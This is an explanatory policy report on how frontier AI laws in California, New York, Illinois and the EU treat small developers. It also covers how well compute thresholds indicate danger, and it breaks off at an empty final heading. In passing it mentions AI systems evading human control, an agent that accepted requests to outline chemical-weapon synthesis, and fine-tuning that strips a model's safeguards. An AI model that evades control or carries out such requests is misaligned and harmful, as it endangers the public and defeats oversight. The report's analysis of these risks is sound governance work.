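# Oversight of dangerous AI capabilities developed by small groups outside the large labs

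## What does it mean for a small group to develop a dangerous capability?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few very rich companies have trained any. Legislators had those companies in mind when they wrote the first laws on frontier AI. The strictest duties in California, New York and the European Union apply only to developers that have used an enormous amount of computing power to train a model, and in the two American states they also depend on the developer's revenue. A university laboratory, a ten-person company or a programmer working alone will rarely reach those thresholds.

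California's legislature recognized this gap when it enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law, in September 2025. In the findings that open the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models that trail the frontier, could one day carry a serious risk of catastrophe, and that the state might then have to legislate again. According to another finding, it waited because it wanted early warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies.

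How much the delay matters depends a good deal on what "small", "dangerous" and "develop" mean, since each word covers several different situations. A small group is an academic team, small company, non-profit or individual with little money and few or no safety staff. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially contribute to mass harm, through misuse or accident. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives as examples helping a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. An ability can meet this definition even if the developer didn't want it or doesn't know about it.

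### Training compute and other basic terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

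For language models, a rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers that a developer knows before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and the training procedure uses about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

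Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP (C = 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13). The European Commission uses that figure as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also pairs it with about 1 billion parameters and a substantial dataset. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the eight reference models that the Commission's experts looked at had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times higher. A developer would reach it by training a model with a trillion parameters on the same 17 trillion tokens. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this much compute would cost around $100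 million or more.

Most of the compute used to develop a model usually goes into pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a large and varied dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, and it takes far less compute. A model is called open-weight when its developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

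Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The method lets others catch up cheaply, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a teacher that already exists.

Biological AI models are a separate family, trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological material. They can be scientifically important even when trained with little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took minimal compute compared with a frontier language model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore set a lower reporting threshold for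 models trained primarily on biological sequences, at 10^23 FLOP instead of the 10^26 for general models. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

Biosafety and biosecurity are easy to confuse. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological material or its accidental release, while biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of biological material and knowledge. If a researcher catches an infection through a torn glove, that is a biosafety failure, whereas a thief taking the same culture from the freezer is a biosecurity failure. A biological AI model can contribute to either kind of failure. A well-meaning laboratory might follow its suggestions and make a virus more dangerous than anyone expected, or a stranger might download it intending to make a weapon.

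### Training, modifying and building around a model

A small group can develop a dangerous capability by training a new specialised model, though a general-purpose frontier model would cost too much. The standard example is MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers repurposed, without needing a frontier developer's budget, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the researchers predicted to be as deadly or deadlier. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, since someone has to make the substance and deliver it.

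A small group can also modify a model that someone else paid to train. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues, who describe the case, add that later research found the copy weaker than the original, so matching ChatGPT would have cost more. It is more worrying that modification can remove safeguards, which are measures a developer takes to reduce harm, such as filtering the training data or restricting access. Someone who holds the weights can try to train a safeguard away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving text about biological hazards out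 of pre-training made one model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after pre-training did. What a small group can do with an open-weight model therefore depends partly on choices a larger developer made when training it.

Finally, a group can use no training compute of its own and build a system around a model it rents over the internet. It might give the model a search engine, the ability to run code, or software that lets it plan and act over many steps (an AI agent). Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter whose abilities depend on the tools available. One of their examples is a research group that connected a language model to the internet and to a remotely controlled laboratory. The group reported that the system in some cases accepted requests to outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical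 weapons. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many improvements made after training help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some help more than a twentyfold increase would.

Who can intervene depends on which of these routes the group takes. If the group rents a model, the provider can monitor its requests and close its account. If the group uses a model whose weights have been published, the company that released them cannot retrieve the copies. If the group trains its own model on its own machines, perhaps no outsider knows the model exists.

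### Accident, negligence and deliberate misuse

Suppose a university team trains a model to predict which mutations would let a virus escape vaccine immunity. The team wants to help vaccine designers, but the same predictions would help someone who wanted to make vaccines fail. Harm could happen by accident, even if the team took reasonable care. It could result from negligence, if the team published the weights without considering how else the model could be used. It could also result from deliberate misuse by a team member or, more plausibly, by a stranger who downloaded the model. Negligence and misuse can easily be part of the same event, as when a stranger misuses weights that the team published carelessly.

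Accidents, negligence and deliberate misuse call for different oversight. Testing and incident reports help with accidents, because other groups can learn from them. The usual answer to negligence is legal liability, perhaps with inspections. But the threat of damages deters only people with something to lose, and a small group may have few assets. A duty to publish a safety plan is close to useless against deliberate misuse, since a malicious group will ignore it or lie. The useful measures against misuse are controls on who gets access, checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA, and criminal law.

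In American negligence law, a developer's duty of care can depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might treat large training compute as one sign that it was. A small biological model would not have used that much compute, so anyone suing its developer would have to argue from the model's subject matter instead.

### Small in staff, budget, compute or revenue

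Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is small by some measures and huge by others. In July 2026 it had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia had just bought a stake, and SSI expected the money to multiply its compute tenfold within a year. Its co-founder Daniel Levy spoke of a small team operating "a big computer". By late August it had raised $7 billion (Globes, 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP while its revenue, including that of its affiliates, stayed below $500 million, California would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one, and it would be exempt from the heavier duties even though it could easily afford them.

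A university team of five may have almost no money of its own, yet belong to an institution with thousands of employees and a large income, and get time on a public supercomputer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by number of employees, and that small entities can build risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It concludes that a developer's size is a poor test of which models need attention.

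Compute matters for oversight because it limits what a group could train from scratch, and money matters because it limits what the group could spend on safety. Revenue is a rough guide to how much money an established business has, but not to how much a start-up that lives on investment has. Safe Superintelligence is not a small group for this purpose, because it could afford to hire a safety department immediately, unlike a three-person laboratory with an expiring grant.

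### The case for regulating only the frontier, and the objection to it

Anderljung and colleagues, from universities, think tanks and AI developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the original case for frontier regulation in 2023. Their argument rests on three features of highly capable general models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. For example, users posted LLaMA's weights online within about a week of its release, although Meta had meant only approved researchers to have them. On this argument, regulators should step in early, while the model is still with its developer.

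They suggested training compute as one simple way to identify the models. It is objective, developers can calculate it in advance, and because compute is expensive, anyone who exceeds the threshold can probably afford to comply. They thought a blanket exemption could be appropriate below a threshold of perhaps 10^26 FLOP, to avoid overburdening "small and academic developers", whose models they expected to add very little to overall risk.

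They left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones such as a model that optimises the virulence of a pathogen, because they thought more targeted rules would suit these models better. They argued that intentionally creating such a dangerous model should already be illegal, and that where the law was unclear, changing it would be "appropriate and urgent". This approach works best for developers who mean harm, and helps much less with the university team, which did not build its vaccine model as a weapon.

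The larger assumption was that capable models would stay expensive, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme partly relies on this. If such models came within reach of "millions of actors rather than a handful", they wrote, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses. They also saw that algorithms would improve, so that the same amount of compute would produce more capability each year, and that someone could take an open model from below the threshold and train it until it exceeded the threshold. They raised the possibility of lowering the threshold over time and setting minimal requirements for publishing models somewhat below it.

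Distillation and open weights have since made it cheaper to follow the frontier, but not to lead it, which supports the 2023 position. If dangerous capabilities appear first at the large developers, monitoring those developers closely gives everyone else some warning and some time to prepare defences. That time is short, because open-weight models are only several months behind. The argument also doesn't apply to specialised models, which can be dangerous without a large developer having built them first.

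Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised the danger of specialised models when he vetoed an earlier state bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 FLOP to train, and to modified versions on which a third party had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that focusing only on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He added: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

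Newsom named no such model in the message and gave no evidence that one was near. He didn't propose rules for small developers either. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He therefore found the bill both too narrow and too strict, and someone could accept one objection without the other. He and Anderljung and colleagues largely agree on the facts about specialised models, but they disagree about whether a law for frontier models is worth having if the other models are left to separate rules that may never be passed.

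The legislation that followed the veto did not act on the objection. Newsom set up a working group, which produced the report by Chayes and colleagues, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* recounts. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped foundation models below the compute cutoff from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The act kept the finding about smaller companies but attached no duty to it. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but in the text that AGORA reproduces, the purpose of the review is to keep those definitions focused on the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers.

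## Which developers do frontier AI laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and all three use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union has much lower compute thresholds and no revenue threshold, but its rules exclude much research and nearly all fine-tuning. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. A small group therefore has few duties anywhere, though the reasons vary by place and some are unrelated to compute.

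### California

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. The act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only predicts protein shapes would probably not meet this definition however much compute its developer used, so lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to cover specialised models.

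Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with its website address, contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items requires the developer to describe what the model could do if misused. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. They also include catastrophic harm, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion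 of property damage, in a single event. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

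The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under the act. The act has more force against smaller developers when it protects safety staff, because an employee can sue any frontier developer that retaliates. A court can then order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees.

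A group that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. The state encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models too, but doesn't ask this of anyone else. Universities are not exempt, but their models are unlikely to reach the threshold.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. The legislature would therefore have to pass another act before SB 53 could apply to a small developer that built something dangerous.

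### New York

New York enacted a first version of its RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and replaced it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and its two classes of developer match California's.

New York's act will require every frontier developer to publish the same basic transparency report as in California, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, points out that New York's act has no protections for whistleblowers. Smaller frontier developers therefore have slightly fewer duties in New York than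 in California.

The section on violations again names only large frontier developers, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Another clause allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops or operates a "large frontier model" without filing an ownership statement, but the act doesn't define a large frontier model. Since only large frontier developers have to file the statement, the clause probably applies to nobody else.

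New York is the only one of the three states that expressly exempts academic research. The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for the state's research institutions. It does not cover non-profit laboratories or universities in other states whose models operate in New York. The exemption changes little today because few academic projects could approach 10^26 operations. If shared academic computing grew large enough, the exemption would free these institutions even from the duty to report incidents.

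The 2025 version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 text has no such clause. A distilled model now has to meet the 10^26 test like any other, and the act does not mention adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. Of the changes in New York, this one is most likely to matter for companies that follow the frontier cheaply, although $5 million is still more than most academic teams could spend.

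New York's law gives officials slightly more discretion than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements. But the act applies only to frontier models, so a developer below the threshold would have a strong case against any rule that covered it. The office may recommend changes to the law in its annual report, which is due starting in 2028.

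### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act. It uses the same thresholds as that act, and its main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers commission an independent audit every year from 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its basic transparency report, 72-hour incident report and whistleblower protections to every frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine lists transparency and incident reports among the duties of large frontier developers from 2028, but the act's provisions on these two reports carry no 2028 start date, so they seem to take effect with the act in January 2027. As in the other two states, penalties apply only to large frontier developers,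 and they go up to $1 million and then $3 million.

The act does not exempt universities, though a public university might argue that it isn't covered because the definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Unlike California and New York, Illinois also makes a small allowance for research. A developer that shares a frontier model mainly so that others can research it has not "deployed" it, and so does not have to provide a transparency report.

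The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since the companies they cover operate nationwide. That is plausible for the largest developers. Because the laws share a template, a small group that moved between these states would face almost the same rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including individuals, public bodies and foreign companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test for such models, which must exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute and be able to generate either language (including speech and computer code) or images or video from text.

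The test can misclassify models in both directions, and the Commission allows for exceptions. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, whereas a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission raised the threshold after its public consultation because the reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the act should cover.

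Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider could meet all of these duties without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, so a cautious start-up that limits its model to research takes on more paperwork than a competitor that gives the same model to everyone. The Commission softens this by letting open-source licences include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, and by letting providers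 verify who their users are.

The act imposes safety duties on providers of general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". It presumes that a model presents this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the model was distilled from a teacher model, the provider must count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A small company could therefore get close to a frontier model's abilities while staying well below 10^25 FLOP.

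The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it concludes that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes designation as a provision for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. None of the three American states has a similar provision. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a model that does only one dangerous thing, even if it does it very well.

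A group that modifies someone else's model usually has no duties as a provider. It becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a start-up would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the Commission considers typical for training a small general-purpose model from scratch. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. Even when one does, the group has to document only its own changes if the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

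Research has its own exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Wernick and colleagues argued in 2025 that publishing code or a model can end the exclusion. The wording gives their argument some support, since a published model is available to people whose purpose isn't research, and the Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, even if it is free.

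A university could reasonably argue that it has not placed a model on the market. That means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a team that posts its weights alongside a journal article may not be engaged in commercial activity. The argument is weaker if a company sponsors the work or a spin-off sells services around the model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

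Unlike the American laws, the EU's rules can penalize small providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for any provider with turnover below €500 million is €15 million, more than most small groups have. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power to fine began on 2 August 2026, together with powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*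 (2025).

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The changes seem to leave all of the tests above in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, considers the act's overall structure intact. The anonymous website Your AI Reference is a weaker source but the most direct. It said before the final vote that the core obligations of general-purpose model providers would stay the same.

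### The United States federal government

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, contained the only American rule written for biological models, a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Companies training models above that threshold would have had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Because the order addressed companies, a university could have disputed whether it applied. The three states adopted the order's other threshold, 10^26 FLOP, but not the lower one, so American law has had no compute threshold specifically for specialised biological models since the order was revoked.

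*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three main proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. All three target frontier AI, and how far any of them would also cover AI below the frontier would depend on the definitions in its final text.

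The White House accord of September 2026 has a much clearer scope because it is voluntary and applies only to the companies that agreed to it. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### Four developers compared

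The table applies these rules to four imaginary developers. A university team trains a DNA model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. A start-up spends 10^21 FLOP fine-tuning an open language model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A programmer working alone builds an agent around a rented model and trains nothing.

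| Rule | University DNA model | Start-up fine-tuning an open model | Well-funded lab without revenue | Lone agent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer: basic report, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protections; no civil penalty | Not covered |
| New York (from 2027) | Not covered; research at a New York university is also exempt | Not covered | Frontier developer: basic report, incident reports in 72 hours; no civil penalty | Not covered |
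| Illinois (from 2027) | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer: basic report, incident reports in 72 hours, whistleblower protections; no civil penalty | Not covered |
| EU, general-purpose model | Probably not: narrow tasks | Not a provider: far below one third of the original compute | Covered once the model is on the EU market | Not a model provider |
| EU, systemic risk | Designation unavailable if the model is not general-purpose | No duties as a modifier | Presumed, with fines possible | Not a model provider |
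| Revoked US order | Above the biological threshold | Below the general threshold | Above the general threshold | No training to report |

The DNA model is about the size of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model that the Arc Institute and its partners trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters (6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP). That is about 20 times the revoked biological threshold and one-fiftieth of the state threshold. In the EU, the model has more than enough compute to count as general-purpose. Strings of DNA letters might count as text, but the model is probably still too narrow to be covered. The Commission puts a weather model and a chess model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, outside the rules because they do only a narrow set of tasks, and designing DNA seems much closer to those tasks than to conversation. The team would then have no safety duties under the EU's model rules,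 even if its tests showed that the model could design a dangerous virus.

The start-up's position is less certain if the open model it starts from took more than 10^26 operations to train. All three states count the original training run together with later fine-tuning when they decide whether a model is a frontier model, so the fine-tuned version could be one. In California and New York, coverage then depends on how much compute "the person has used", which should protect a start-up that did only the fine-tuning. Illinois's definition omits those words and covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Someone could read that to include the compute inherited from the original developer. That reading would be strained, and a start-up without large revenue would face no civil penalty under it.

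It is similarly unclear in the EU whether fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards makes a developer a provider. Such fine-tuning uses far too little compute to meet the one-third test. But that test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model does so. According to its own FAQ, however, developers become providers only when they exceed one third.

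A laboratory without revenue takes on duties at different points in California and the EU. In California it becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, so it must report incidents and protect whistleblowers even if it never releases the model. In the EU its duties depend on the model reaching the market, which can include using it internally to provide a service to others. A laboratory that only does research with its model is not covered. Outside investment would not necessarily make the laboratory a large frontier developer under the American state laws, which add the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the laboratory or are under common control with it. Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence would bring in Nvidia's revenue only if it gave Nvidia control. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a laboratory whose sales went from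 nothing to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

The agent developer has no duties as a model developer anywhere, though the EU's separate rules for AI systems may apply, depending on what the agent does. If the agent caused a catastrophe while running on a rented frontier model, the American state laws would require the company that trained the model to report it, provided the model had materially contributed. If the agent ran on an open model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, nobody would have to report anything under these laws. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the states, but the laws define those incidents in terms of frontier models, so a voluntary report about the open model would not be covered either.

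## How well does training compute indicate danger?

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP work like a cheap medical screening test, which picks out people for a slower and more expensive examination rather than diagnosing them. Like such a test, the thresholds make errors in both directions, flagging some large models that are harmless and clearing some small ones that are dangerous.

When a model that isn't dangerous crosses the threshold, its developer loses some money and staff time if it only has to notify a regulator and test the model. It would lose far more if it had to stop training. A dangerous model below the threshold is not examined under these laws, and nearly everything small groups build is below it.

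Medical researchers measure how often a screening test misses a disease by following up people who tested negative. None of the frontier AI laws requires a similar follow-up of models below the compute threshold, so the laws will not reveal what share of dangerous models the threshold misses. The debate about compute therefore relies mostly on evidence about how developers make models more capable.

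### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues in detail that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models. The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data, such as the next word in unseen text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they fail when people rely on them. Each step is only a correlation, so compute predicts loss better than it predicts danger. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

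Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the time they will run. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week at its rated speed. Ten of them would need about a year to reach 10^23 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed. A cloud company could make a similar estimate for a customer without seeing any code. Governments have made little use of this so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and the United States relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

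Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the news outlet Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends thresholds because they spare developers with little money. It argues that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of tests on models that plainly pose no risk. Other simple filters have their own problems. The number of users, for example, is unknown until after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests track risk better than compute does. They would use compute to decide which models to examine, and the results to decide what the developer must do.

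This defence is about where dangerous capabilities will first appear. Transformer expressly sets aside what to do once better algorithms let smaller models acquire the same capabilities, which is the period that matters most for overseeing small groups.

### How quickly better algorithms weaken a threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Researchers then find better model designs, training methods and ways of choosing data, and later developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every h months, then after t months it is:

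C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

A fall from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP is a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings (2^10 = 1,024). If each halving takes h months, the fall takes about 10h months.

Estimates of h, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given capability halves, differ widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. If the yearly factor is r, then h = 12 × log 2 / log r.

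| Yearly fall in compute needed | h | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time from 10^26 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The cost of training falls just as steeply. Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 estimate of around $100 million for 10^26 FLOP implies roughly $100,000 for 10^23. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much compute every year, a capability whose compute requirement took 6.3 years to fall to 10^23 FLOP would by then cost about $20,000 to train. A small group would still have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts, but the cost of chips would no longer prevent it from developing the capability.

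The same arithmetic shows how outdated a fixed threshold can become. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 3 × 10^24 now. If it falls tenfold a year, the same capability would need roughly 10^23, the level at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. That capability may not have been dangerous, though. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the order came out, so the threshold was a guess about where danger might begin.

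10h may be too short for small groups, for two reasons that both give rich developers an advantage. The first is that some improvements work much better in large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. He guesses that companies measure progress by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. If so, a group training at 10^23 FLOP would gain less than the headline rate, though nobody has published data showing how much less. The second reason is that a company can keep a method secret for months or years.

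### What OpenAI's loss data add

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave loss figures for the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. It proposed loss, or the equivalent measure perplexity, as a common yardstick for AI developers. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, analysed the figures. They covered 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

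The published curve does not justify dividing h by seven, because loss falls both when a company spends more compute and when it uses compute better, and the curve does not separate the two. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the jump came when OpenAI, after failing to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and some of the drop came from larger runs that no small group could copy and that a compute threshold would flag. The sample of code was also small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The METR analysis gives some reason to suspect that h is getting shorter at the frontier, but no new value for it.

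### Who discovers the better algorithms

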